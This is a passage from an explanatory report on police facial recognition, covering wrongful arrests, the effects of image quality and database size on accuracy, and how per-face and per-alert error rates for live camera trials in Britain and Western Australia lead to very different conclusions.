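One reply is that PCAST wrote about evidence in court, while a face match only gives detectives a lead. PCAST partly supports this, since it accepts that investigators may use "exploratory approaches" as well as established science and reserves the higher standard for prosecution. SWGDE, a working group of digital-evidence practitioners, likewise says that police must treat results only as leads and investigate further before acting. Garvie concedes that detectives follow up dubious sources, including, in some departments, psychics.

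Even so, a detective has to decide how much checking a lead needs, and that depends on how often such leads are wrong. The calculation is

odds that the match is right, after a check = odds before × strength of the new evidence

Suppose a detective finds that the candidate was near the shop that day and, for simplicity, that this would be true of every guilty candidate and one innocent candidate in ten. The evidence then multiplies the odds that the candidate is guilty by ten. If one match in 40 is wrong, the odds rise from 39 to 1 to 390 to 1. If half the matches are wrong, they rise from even to only 10 to 1, and about one in 11 people arrested on this evidence would be innocent. The detective has the same file in both cases and can't tell which applies without knowing the starting odds.

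Garvie found that few police policies, if any, specify what counts as enough corroboration or state that it should be independent of the search. In Michigan, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the State Police print a warning on their reports that a match "is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest".

Some cases have rested on little evidence beyond the facial recognition lead. In New Jersey, the only further step a detective took before Nijeer Parks's arrest was to compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot. Parks spent ten days in jail for a crime he didn't commit. In New York, detectives investigating a sock theft texted the candidate's picture to the witness and asked whether this was the man who had often been in the store. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes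 wrongful arrests in Florida to police treating candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. But Garvie also found cases in which officers gathered separate and compelling evidence, such as an independent eyewitness.

The police are right that a search needn't meet a courtroom standard before a detective may look into the result. But that argument applies only when the detective does look into it. When a match is the main reason for an arrest, the police are using it as evidence, even if it is labelled as something else on the form.

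### Useful, on conditions

Other researchers accept much of this criticism but still want police to have the technology. Rudin and Bushway (2021) argued in *A Truth Serum for Your Personal Perspective on Facial Recognition Software*, published in *Translational Criminology* magazine, that the subject is more complicated than a choice for or against a ban. They treat face recognition as another forensic comparison tool, like fingerprints, which can smudge, and DNA samples, which can be contaminated. Investigators have learned to work within those limits. Rudin and Bushway expect more solved crimes with little collateral harm if police hold face searches to the same professional standards, according to Biometric Update's *Take the shine and target off face biometrics, say researchers*. They want strict standards for both algorithms and operators, and they consider mass surveillance a separate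 and serious problem.

They also advise police to avoid low-resolution pictures from old or cheap CCTV cameras, comparing such pictures to smudged fingerprints. Police often have no other pictures, so a force that followed this advice would have to give up some of the searches it most wants to run.

Maria Cuellar and her colleagues, who compared the software so favourably with fingerprint examiners, support its use only if it is validated and regulated. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, they say that measuring the algorithm's accuracy isn't enough, and that researchers must also measure how accurate the method is when officers use it, including what they do to the pictures first. They cite PCAST and argue that face recognition must meet the standards courts apply to other forensic methods as it moves closer to use as evidence. They agree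 with Garvie that this test is missing, but are much more hopeful about what it would show.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, take a similar view in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). They separate problems that better software can solve from those that need training, better procedures, limits on use or regulation, and suggest that some uses may need a ban. They also say the technology can be "a powerful aid" in criminal and missing-person investigations. In an accompanying news release, *Advances in Facial Recognition Technology Have Outpaced Laws, Regulations*, they ask legislators to consider compulsory training and certification for operators and decision-makers, particularly in policing.

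The conditional view is attractive, but it matters whether police must meet the conditions before they use facial recognition or only afterwards. Police in the United States have run face searches since 2001. Garvie compares this to older forensic methods, which courts and police trusted for decades before anyone tested them properly. She thinks it may be right to end police use altogether if nobody can establish strong safeguards. Someone who holds the conditional view could consistently support either a pause or careful use while the studies go on. The choice depends partly on how often the present process fails, which nobody knows.

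### If the software were perfect

Some opponents object to police use of facial recognition however accurate it is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wants it banned. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the group's position that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". Gerchick and Cagle write that a government with a perfect system could follow people as they leave home, go to a protest or visit a doctor. Better accuracy would make that easier. The ACLU supports a federal moratorium on use by police and immigration agencies.

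This argument is about power and privacy, so error rates can't refute it. It applies most directly to live cameras and other wide surveillance, and is weaker against a single search for the person in a robbery video, although the same gallery and software could be used for both.

### The disputed facts

The other disagreements are largely about facts that researchers could establish:

- **Do test scores carry over to police work?** Vendors expect the best algorithms to stay accurate on police photographs and databases. Critics expect a large drop.
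- **How should testers count errors?** A live system's false alerts look rare as a share of all the people who walk past, and may look common as a share of the alerts.
- **Do errors fall equally on different groups?** The ACLU points to algorithms with good overall scores that produced several times as many false positives for Black men as for white men. What matters for police is whether such gaps remain at the settings they use.
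- **Do human reviewers catch false matches?** The defence of face search as a mere lead assumes that they usually do. Garvie thinks the review may be the riskiest step of all.

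## Whether test scores carry over to police images and databases

NIST's best scores come from searches with clear photographs of people facing the camera. A detective may have only a small, blurred image of a face from a ceiling camera, and may search a database several times the size of NIST's largest gallery. Poorer images and larger databases both make the task harder, but how much harder depends on the algorithm and on whether the system applies a threshold.

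### Blurred and low-resolution pictures

Real crime footage is a poor source for measuring the effect of image quality, because nobody can film the same robber at ten levels of blur. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar and her colleagues got round this by using people who don't exist. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a program that makes realistic portraits, and ran an experiment in four steps:

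1. They drew 167 undamaged faces at random as the gallery.
2. They drew 167 faces as probe images, of which 83 had a true match in the gallery and 84 did not.
3. They damaged the probe images in one of five ways, each at several strengths. They changed the contrast or the brightness, added motion blur, turned the head, or lowered the resolution.
4. They compared every probe image with the whole gallery using ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, and counted every face that passed a fixed threshold as a match.

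The experiment was repeated 256 times with new random samples. Misses rose as image quality fell, most steeply with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common in images close to their original quality and mostly fell as the images got worse, although very low contrast or high brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

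Cuellar and colleagues suggest that damage to an image makes the face in it less similar to everybody's, so fewer strangers pass the threshold. They conclude that false matches may be most likely with good pictures, which investigators have the least reason to doubt.

The pattern is more useful than the exact rates, because the experiment used one algorithm, generated faces, and a gallery about 100,000 times smaller than Britain's Police National Database. It also tested one kind of damage at a time, while real footage is often dark, blurred and badly angled at once. Each true match was an undamaged version of the same generated picture, whereas a real suspect's mugshot may be years old and show a different haircut. On the other hand, the researchers made the software process pictures in which it couldn't detect a face, which probably made it look worse than a normal system.

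Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, seem to contradict the result on false positives. They used real mugshots of about 26,400 people, took the newest picture of each person as the probe image and searched for a match among the older ones. They set no threshold and counted an error whenever a stranger ranked above the right person. With the original pictures, this almost never happened. As they shrank the probe images, accuracy stayed high at first and then fell sharply. When the images were reduced from 224 pixels square to 28, ArcFace put a stranger first in more than 10% of searches for women.

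Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold. In Bhatta and colleagues' tests, blur barely changed the strangers' scores but lowered the right person's score, until the best-scoring stranger overtook it. Here is a made-up example with a threshold of 0.60:

| Probe image | Right person's score | Best stranger's score | Result with the threshold | First candidate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
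| Clear | 0.80 | 0.45 | Right person | Right person |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.43 | Nobody | Stranger |

A bad picture tends to produce a miss in a system with a threshold and a wrong name in a system without one. Many police searches have no threshold, so Bhatta and colleagues' result is more relevant to them.

However, Grother shows that the false match rate (FMR) at a given threshold can rise when a face is very small or the head is turned, so a threshold doesn't always protect people from false matches when pictures are bad. He describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other conditions within which an algorithm should work, and warns against giving a neural network pictures from outside it.

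Combinations of problems can also be much worse than each one alone. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that when faces were shrunk to 37 pixels square, no search put a stranger first in any group tested. The next test used a level of blur that harmed the scores about as much, and added sunglasses. With one algorithm, 4.5% of the searches for white women then put a stranger first.

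### A line-up of look-alikes

Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) reported a larger fall in accuracy, from above 95% to as low as 65%, in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*. They tested two algorithms, FaceNet from 2015 and ArcFace from 2019, on real web photographs and on 200,000 computer-made pictures of 8,000 imaginary people. For each probe image, they made a line-up of six faces, which were another picture of the same person and pictures of the five most similar-looking other people. The software succeeded if it gave the right face the highest score. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

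| Probe images | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Real web photographs | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Computer-made faces | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Computer-made faces in low light, with turned heads and dark glasses or masks | 63.1% | 88.4% |

Most of the drop came from the look-alikes rather than the bad pictures. FaceNet's score was already down to 75.5% on the undamaged computer-generated faces, and it went back up to 94.9% when Norman and colleagues chose five people who looked less like the suspect.

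That still matters for police, since the top of a candidate list from a large database is also full of look-alikes. But 65% doesn't measure the accuracy of a police search, because the right person was always in the line-up, both algorithms are now old, and the newer one performed far better.

### Footage from real cameras

Researchers have also tested algorithms on real surveillance video. One benchmark, IJB-S, has footage of 202 people at a US Defense Department site, which testers compare with good-quality portraits. Kim and colleagues report that the best published academic algorithm ranked the right person first about 73% of the time. On TinyFace, a set of faces averaging 20 by 16 pixels, the best algorithm did so about 76% of the time. They consider both benchmarks far from solved. Facial details are often missing from such pictures, so the software has to rely on features such as a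 beard or hair colour, which many people share.

These results are for academic algorithms, and some commercial ones may do better. There is also little real footage to test on. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) describes a new collection from an indoor security camera, in two versions with 102 and 130 people. Tests on sets of that size can show that accuracy falls on CCTV, but not how often an algorithm finds the right person among millions.

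### How the size of the database matters

Every extra face in a gallery is another chance for a false match. If the person in the probe image isn't in the gallery, the chance that one comparison produces no false match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N comparisons produces one is that number multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is one minus the result:

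FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

Here is what the formula gives for an FMR of one in a million:

| People in the gallery | Average false matches per search | Target-absent searches that return someone (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 167, as in Cuellar and colleagues' experiment | 0.000167 | 0.017% |
| 48,000 | 0.048 | 4.7% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 19 million, slightly more than the Police National Database | 19 | Almost 100% |

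The same algorithm at the same threshold would therefore look almost perfect in the small experiment but return many false matches in a national search.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software had the same problem on a smaller scale. At the 0.80 setting, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the gallery of about 180,000 images still returned someone. If the formula held, the figure for a gallery of 16.5 million images would be about 92%.

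The formula is only a rough guide because the comparisons in a search aren't independent. An ordinary-looking or blurred face may resemble hundreds of strangers, while a distinctive one may resemble nobody. Suppose searches average one false match each, but a tenth of the probe images produce all the false matches. Then at most 10% of searches return a stranger, instead of the 63% the formula predicts, and those searches return about ten strangers each.

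The make-up of the gallery also affects accuracy. Twins and siblings produce many more false matches than random strangers. Argueta and colleagues point out that accuracy depends mostly on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men harder but hardly affects searches for women. Bhatta and colleagues note from NIST's reports that some commercial systems don't run a search as a simple series of separate comparisons. One-to-one scores therefore don't reliably predict those systems' search errors.

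NIST's mugshot tests use a gallery of realistic size, which gives a better measure of accuracy. The leading algorithms still miss very few people when searching a gallery of 12 million, even at a strict threshold, so gallery size evidently isn't a serious obstacle when the photographs are good.

With bad photographs, even a modest increase in gallery size makes searches less accurate. Kim and colleagues added 10,000 strangers to the 202-person gallery used for the surveillance footage. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%. With a threshold that let 1% of searches for people not in the gallery return someone, the share that found the right person fell from 46.1% to 38.0%. The two problems make each other worse because a bad picture lowers the right person's score, while a bigger gallery raises the highest score among the strangers.

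Argueta and colleagues measured the second effect directly. They removed eight men's pictures from the gallery, searched it for those men, and recorded how similar the top-ranked stranger was to the probe image. The average similarity was 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. Eight men are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase with gallery size is consistent with earlier research. In the Robert Williams case, police searched 49 million photographs, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest of these galleries.

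### Forecasts for whole populations

Researchers can't easily test an algorithm on the face of everyone in a country, so they have to extrapolate. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, devised a way to predict accuracy in a large population from results in smaller ones. In the simplest version, the method sees each person as a fixed set of details, and it has to guess among people whose details are the same. The share of people it identifies correctly is

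correctness = average over everyone of 1 / (number of people with the same details)

In a group of four people, a method might be unable to distinguish three from one another but able to distinguish the fourth. The first three each have a one-in-three chance of being identified correctly and the fourth is certain to be, so the correctness is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 4 = 50%.

Rocher and colleagues found that a curve based on this idea fits a real face algorithm's results fairly well, even though the algorithm doesn't sort people into such neat groups. The curve has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of identifying information the method has and one for how unevenly that information is spread, since some people are distinctive and others have many lookalikes. Accuracy can fall very fast as the number of people grows. A method that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000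 would identify only about 21% among 10,000.

Using results for up to a million faces, Rocher and colleagues predicted that a version of FaceNet would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph among all 7.53 billion people on Earth. Supporters of facial recognition can cite this as a remarkable result for an old algorithm, while critics can point out that it would still be wrong about 38% of the time, even though the right person was always among those searched.

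The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, from a million people to a world population about 7,500 times larger. When Rocher and colleagues tested their method on face recognition and similar techniques, it was typically off by about 10 percentage points for a population ten times larger than the sample, and by about 23 points for one a thousand times larger. Canmetin and colleagues, who include Rocher, cite this research when they warn that accuracy could fall much further in nationwide policing. That is plausible, but a police force can't use the 62% figure to predict how a 2026 algorithm would perform on its own database.

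### Searching for someone who isn't there

The accuracy figures from Rocher and colleagues and from the line-up study all assume that the right person is in the gallery, which nobody knows in a real investigation. King (2023), a researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, tested the opposite case by searching for his own face in a mugshot collection that didn't include him. He got ten candidates, with scores from 0.33 to 0.37. He considers scores above 0.7 a likely match, so someone who checked the scores could have guessed that he wasn't there, but someone who looked only at the ranked faces would have had ten men to choose from.

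Without a threshold, even the best algorithm ranks a stranger first whenever the person sought is not in the gallery. Bhatta and colleagues therefore say that nobody can draw general conclusions about false positives in police work without knowing how often the person is missing.

It is unknown how often the offender is in the database being searched, and this is hard to determine from ordinary police records. When a search leads nowhere, the offender may not have been in the database, the software may have missed them, or the reviewer may have rejected the right face. Solved cases are a biased sample, because offenders the police have already photographed are easier to catch.

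Match rates also don't settle whether test scores carry over to police images. New York detectives got possible matches in about a quarter of their requests in 2018, while Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a far lower rate for Scotland. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and the police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition. A search effectively can't find an offender whose photograph is unusable, even though the police have a record of them.

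Police can reduce the number of target-absent searches, where the offender isn't in the database, by using a bigger one. A mugshot gallery leaves out everyone the police have never photographed, whereas driving-licence photographs cover a large part of the adult population. But in searches where the offender is still missing, the bigger database also contains closer look-alikes. Whether it is worth using depends on how many more offenders it includes, which nobody has measured.

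### Edited photographs

Police sometimes edit a poor picture to try to make it usable. Garvie found several cases, including one in which a stranger's open eyes were pasted over a suspect's closed ones. Cuellar and colleagues mention an officer who pasted facial features from sharp photographs onto a low-quality picture of a suspect before searching.

Adding another person's eyes to a police image can make the search results look better while making them less reliable. Sharper eyes may help the software detect and align the face, and may even raise the top score, but the search is then partly for people who resemble the person whose eyes were added.

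Cropping a picture or correcting its brightness is much less drastic, since it adds nobody else's features. But it isn't always harmless, as very bright pictures could produce many false positives in Cuellar and colleagues' experiment. Software that sharpens faces falls somewhere in between. It can add detail that the camera never recorded, based on other people's faces in its training data, and the result may look convincing without being the suspect's face.

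None of the experiments above tested pasted features, and Grother's claim that a good search will succeed 100% of the time explicitly excludes manipulated images. Accuracy scores from unedited photographs therefore don't support a match made with an edited one. A detective could at least search with the original as well. If the top candidate appears only when searching with the edited version, the edit may have produced the match.

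### Do newer algorithms solve the problem?

Vendors can reply that much of this evidence comes from academic or outdated software, and that the best algorithms now handle difficult pictures well. NIST's video tests support this reply. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. For each set of videos, they fixed the total number of false positives and counted the people the software missed.

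| Footage | People in the gallery | False positives allowed | Misses, best of 2015 | Misses, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, some old cameras | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| TV journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

This improvement is so large that the worst figures from older studies are a poor guide to what a police force could buy today. The 2024 tests also included new long-distance footage. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even through heavily distorted air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

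Accuracy on still pictures has improved too. In NIST's March 2025 results, one company's algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches with webcam pictures among 1.6 million mugshots, yet placed 11th, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a presentation for the vendor ROC, found that the leading mugshot scores had barely changed in three years, while errors on border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. Most progress now seems to be on harder pictures, which are the kind police need algorithms to handle.

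Still, the webcam pictures come from service desks, and the 99.93% figure covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. The video galleries are small by police standards. At the same false match rate, a search of 19 million people would produce about 400 times as many false matches as a search of 48,000, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this would make the software miss more people. Video also gives the software many frames to choose from, while a detective may have only one still. Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal, so a force with older software can't rely on the best algorithms' results.

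On this evidence, a force with a leading algorithm can expect accuracy close to the test scores when it has a clear picture of an uncovered face, but not when it has a face of 30 pixels, because no algorithm can recover detail the camera didn't record. For pictures between those extremes, the force would have to test its own system. Bhatta and colleagues suggest measuring the blur and resolution of each probe image and setting limits for the particular algorithm and database. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) reports that filtering out poor frames made matching more reliable in CCTV footage of about 600 people. King thinks police may need to reject poor pictures when they investigate minor crimes. They would lose some genuine leads, but a crime such as shoplifting doesn't justify the risk of arresting the wrong person.

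## How the choice of denominator changes the error rate of live systems

Live facial recognition avoids some of the problems of searching with a single blurred still. The camera usually films each face several times, the watchlist is fairly short, and the system ignores scores below its threshold. Its error rates also look very low, but they depend on whether the police divide the errors by the number of faces scanned or by the number of alerts.

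The Western Australia Police Force trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near a marked van. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments and raised 292 alerts, of which nine were incorrect. The force gave the error rate as 0.00065% and said this reflected "a high level of system accuracy".

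That figure is nine errors divided by all the faces scanned, or about one in 153,000. Nine errors divided by 292 alerts is 3.1%, or about one in 32. Both calculations are correct, but the second rate is more than 4,700 times the first.

The rate per face matters to shoppers who aren't on the watchlist and want to know how likely the cameras are to flag them by mistake. The rate per alert (the false discovery rate) matters to an officer who has received an alert and has to decide how to approach the person. An officer who thought only 0.00065% of alerts were wrong would be far too confident.

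Even the 3.1% is a rough estimate, because nine errors in 292 alerts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.8%. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports that two of the 33 alerts in the first week, or 6%, were wrong.

### How to get from one rate to the other

The false discovery rate depends on how often the system flags people who aren't on the watchlist (FPIR), how often it finds people who are (TPIR), and how many of the passers-by are on the list. If N people walk past and a share s of them are listed, then

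false alerts = N × (1 − s) × FPIR

correct alerts = N × s × TPIR

The false discovery rate is the false alerts divided by all the alerts. N cancels out, which leaves

false discovery rate = (1 − s) × FPIR / [(1 − s) × FPIR + s × TPIR]

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a system with an FPIR of 0.01% and a TPIR of 90%. The table shows how the results change with the number of listed people in the crowd.

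| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.01% | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.01% | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 0.01% | 1% |

The rate per face barely changes, because almost everyone in the crowd is unlisted and the rate is nearly equal to the FPIR. The share of alerts that are wrong falls from 92% to 1% only because more listed people are in the crowd.

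Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, uses a similar example to argue against live cameras. It imagines a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% that scans 100,000 innocent people and one suspect. The system raises 100 false alarms, so an alert has a 99% chance of pointing to an innocent person. The arithmetic is right, and it shows why "99.9% accurate" can describe a system whose alerts are nearly all wrong. But the assumed error rate is about 150 times the rate police in Western Australia reported. At 0.1%, their trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts instead of nine.

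Critics use the 0.1% figure, but so does the Home Office, which set it as the target for a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, and the trial ended with two interventions, one arrest and no incorrect alerts. That was a good result, but seven false alerts would also have met the target. In that case, if both interventions followed correct alerts, seven of the nine alerts would have been wrong.

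Where the cameras are used also affects the share of alerts that are wrong. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts. Alerts were more than three times as common per face in the rest of the trial, presumably because fewer people on the watchlist go to the fair. If false alerts were as common per face at the show as in the whole trial, one or two of those 15 alerts would have been wrong, or about 10%, compared with under 3% elsewhere.

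The choice of names for the watchlist also changes the error rate. The Western Australian alerts identified 146 registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. If the force had left this group off the list and made the same nine errors, about 6% of its alerts would have been wrong instead of 3%. A force can therefore lower its false discovery rate by listing more people who are likely to walk past the cameras, even if it has little reason to stop them.

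### The early trials

The first British trials had much worse results. South Wales Police used live recognition at 15 events in 2017 and early 2018, and its system raised 2,685 alerts. Of these, 2,451 (91%) were false, according to figures the force released and The Verge reported.

Most of the false alerts came from the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017, where 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were false. At the other events combined, 154 of 215 alerts (72%) were false, so the final alone doesn't explain the poor result.

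Even this result would have looked respectable as a rate per face scanned. If the cameras had scanned a million faces at the final (a hypothetical figure), the force could have reported an error rate of 0.23%. Its press release instead mentioned 2,000 positive matches and 450 arrests over nine months. The 2,000 matches far exceed the 234 correct live alerts, probably because the force also counted searches made after the event.

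Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, campaigned on the error rate per alert. Its 2018 report put the Metropolitan Police's failure rate at 98% and said the force had misidentified 95 people at the previous year's Notting Hill Carnival. ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* summarised the finding as the police misidentifying innocent people "more than nine times out of 10". A reader could easily take that to mean that the system flagged nine in ten innocent passers-by, which is as wrong as taking 0.00065% to be the chance that an alert is false.

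An independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials, published in 2019, confirmed only eight of 42 matches as correct, according to Canmetin and colleagues. The false discovery rate was therefore at most 81%, a figure often quoted as the error rate itself. The true rate may have been lower, because a match can remain unconfirmed when officers don't stop the person or lose them in the crowd. Even so, a confirmed success rate of 19% was poor for a system used to send officers after people in the street.

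These older results are good evidence that police once used live systems whose alerts were mostly wrong, but they provide very little evidence about the systems police use today.

### London's recent figures

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 counts ten false alerts. The force scanned more than three million faces and gave a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The name is unfortunate, because it sounds like the share of alerts that are false, when it's actually the number of false alerts per face. (Eight of the ten involved Black people, which the force said was too small a sample to show a real imbalance.)

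*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that the same deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, the system raised at least 972 alerts, and the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that were wrong, was at most about 1%.

The true share of alerts that were wrong was probably lower. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. If so, there were probably more than 1,900 alerts, and only about half a percent of them were wrong. The objection raises a serious concern about whom the police choose to look for, but it makes the system look more accurate.

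In South Wales in 2017, live facial recognition produced about ten false alerts for every correct one. In London in 2024–25, it produced, on these assumptions, at least 96 correct alerts for every false one. The ratio of correct to false alerts was roughly a thousand times higher in London, though the forces, crowds and watchlists were different. Better software surely explains much of the improvement. Stricter thresholds and watchlists that include more local people may explain some of the rest.

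The Western Australian trial is a fairer comparison with London. The force modelled it on the Metropolitan Police's methods and planned to use the same algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). The trial's error rate per face was about twice London's, and its error rate per alert was at least three times as high. Both rates are still far below the 2017 figures. Essex Police, who use another supplier, also had a far lower error rate per alert than in 2017, with one wrong alert in 61, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

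Two later trials in London show that the rate of false alerts per face reveals little about the share of alerts that are wrong. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, south London, which scanned almost half a million faces and produced one false alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests, so by the same reasoning as before, no more than about 0.6% of the alerts were wrong.

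The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, also scanned over 500,000 faces in a London trial and had one false match, so their error rate per face was practically the same as Croydon's. But *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial did not lead directly to any arrests. The share of alerts that were wrong depends on how many were correct, and would be 10% if there were nine correct alerts and 100% if there were none.

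| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 15 events | Not reported | 2,451 | Unknown | 91% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | About 1% at most |
| Croydon, 2025–26 | Almost 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | About 0.6% at most |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | Unknown |
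| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

### Listed people who walked past unnoticed

None of these counts includes misses, because normally nobody knows which listed people walked past without an alert. In Western Australia, the system immediately deletes the data on every face that doesn't trigger an alert. This is a sensible protection for the public, but it means nobody can go back and check for misses.

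The Western Australian trial had 283 correct alerts, but the numbers the force published don't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed. If it found 89% of the listed people who passed, which is the Home Office's figure for a live system, it missed about 35. If it found only half, it missed 283.

Western Australia Police Force describes its threshold as "conservative". That is a reasonable choice when a mistake means stopping an innocent person, but the force probably achieves some of its low error rate by accepting more misses.

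In an extreme example at Holyhead, the system scanned 2,038 faces during the first three days and raised no alerts. The table in the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the incorrect alert rate as 0. That may mean that nobody on the watchlist travelled through the port, or that the software missed everyone who did, so the rate does not show whether the system worked.

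Only a test with known people can settle this, such as Mansfield's study with volunteers, which is where the 89% comes from.

### Who decides that an alert was correct

An alert counts as correct only if someone establishes that the person in the street is the person on the list. In Western Australia, officers look at the two pictures, the similarity score and conditions such as the lighting, and then may speak to the person to confirm who they are. A check of identity documents or fingerprints is good evidence, and much stronger than an officer's view that the two faces look alike, because the software selected the pair for their resemblance.

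Some alerts never get a proper check, because officers may be busy with somebody else or the person may disappear into a station. A force could count such an alert as correct, count it as incorrect or leave it out. The choice can change the result a lot because there are so few errors. If ten of the 283 alerts counted as correct in Western Australia were mistakes that officers never checked, the share of wrong alerts would double to 6.5%. The error rate per face would also double, but it would still seem negligible at 0.0014%.

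The published outcomes don't show how many of the alerts officers confirmed. In the first week there were 33 alerts, but the police reported 42 outcomes, made up of 19 arrests, two welfare checks and meetings with 21 registered sex offenders. Some people must have been counted twice, for instance as a registered offender and as an arrest. At the Perth Royal Show there were 15 alerts but only 10 reported outcomes, made up of three arrests and seven registered offenders.

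The forces also evaluate their own deployments. Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that the Metropolitan Police hadn't released the full evaluation of the Croydon pilot, so outsiders couldn't verify the reported figure of one false alert. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, doesn't suggest that the figure is false. It concedes that such figures weaken objections based on inaccuracy, and puts more weight on the effects of mass scanning on privacy and democracy. In Western Australia, the privacy assessment promised independent audits as well as reviews after each deployment, and the trial has now moved to an internal evaluation.

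### When the rate per face is the right one

Police have good reason to count errors per face, because live recognition scans everybody and the public can fairly ask how often it gets an ordinary person into trouble. This happens very rarely. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley defended the technology by saying that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with only 12 false alerts.

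The rate per face is also a better measure of the software. It doesn't depend on how many wanted people walk past, whereas the rate per alert can make a good system look bad when few do. If a system's only alert of the day is wrong, its error rate per alert is 100%, even though it may have handled 20,000 other people correctly. A force should start with the rate per face if it wants to compare two thresholds or estimate how many false alerts to expect at a football match. It should also give the size of the watchlist, which was about 4,000 people in Western Australia, because a longer list produces more false alerts at the same threshold.

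Even for the public, the rate needs careful reading, because one person can be counted as many faces. A system that deletes the data on unmatched faces can't recognise repeat passers-by, so it counts a regular commuter again on each trip. Someone who walked past cameras like Croydon's twice every working day would pass them about 500 times a year. At one false alert per 500,000 faces, the average risk for such a commuter would be about one in 1,000 a year. The risk would be much higher for someone who closely resembles a person on the list, and practically zero for most others.

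Even a low error rate produces more false alerts as police scan more people. The Home Office announced in January 2026 that it would pay for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total to 50. If British forces scanned 100 million faces a year with London's error rate, they would get about 330 false alerts.

Once an alert has appeared, an officer needs to know how often alerts are wrong, preferably for similar places and the same watchlist, rather than the error rate per face scanned. When officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, after a false alert in London in 2024, it made no difference to him how many thousands of people had walked past without trouble. If 1% or 3% of alerts are wrong, it is reasonable to talk to the person, but over a busy year an officer who treats every alert as proof will eventually detain somebody who has done nothing.

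## Whether errors fall equally on different groups at police settings

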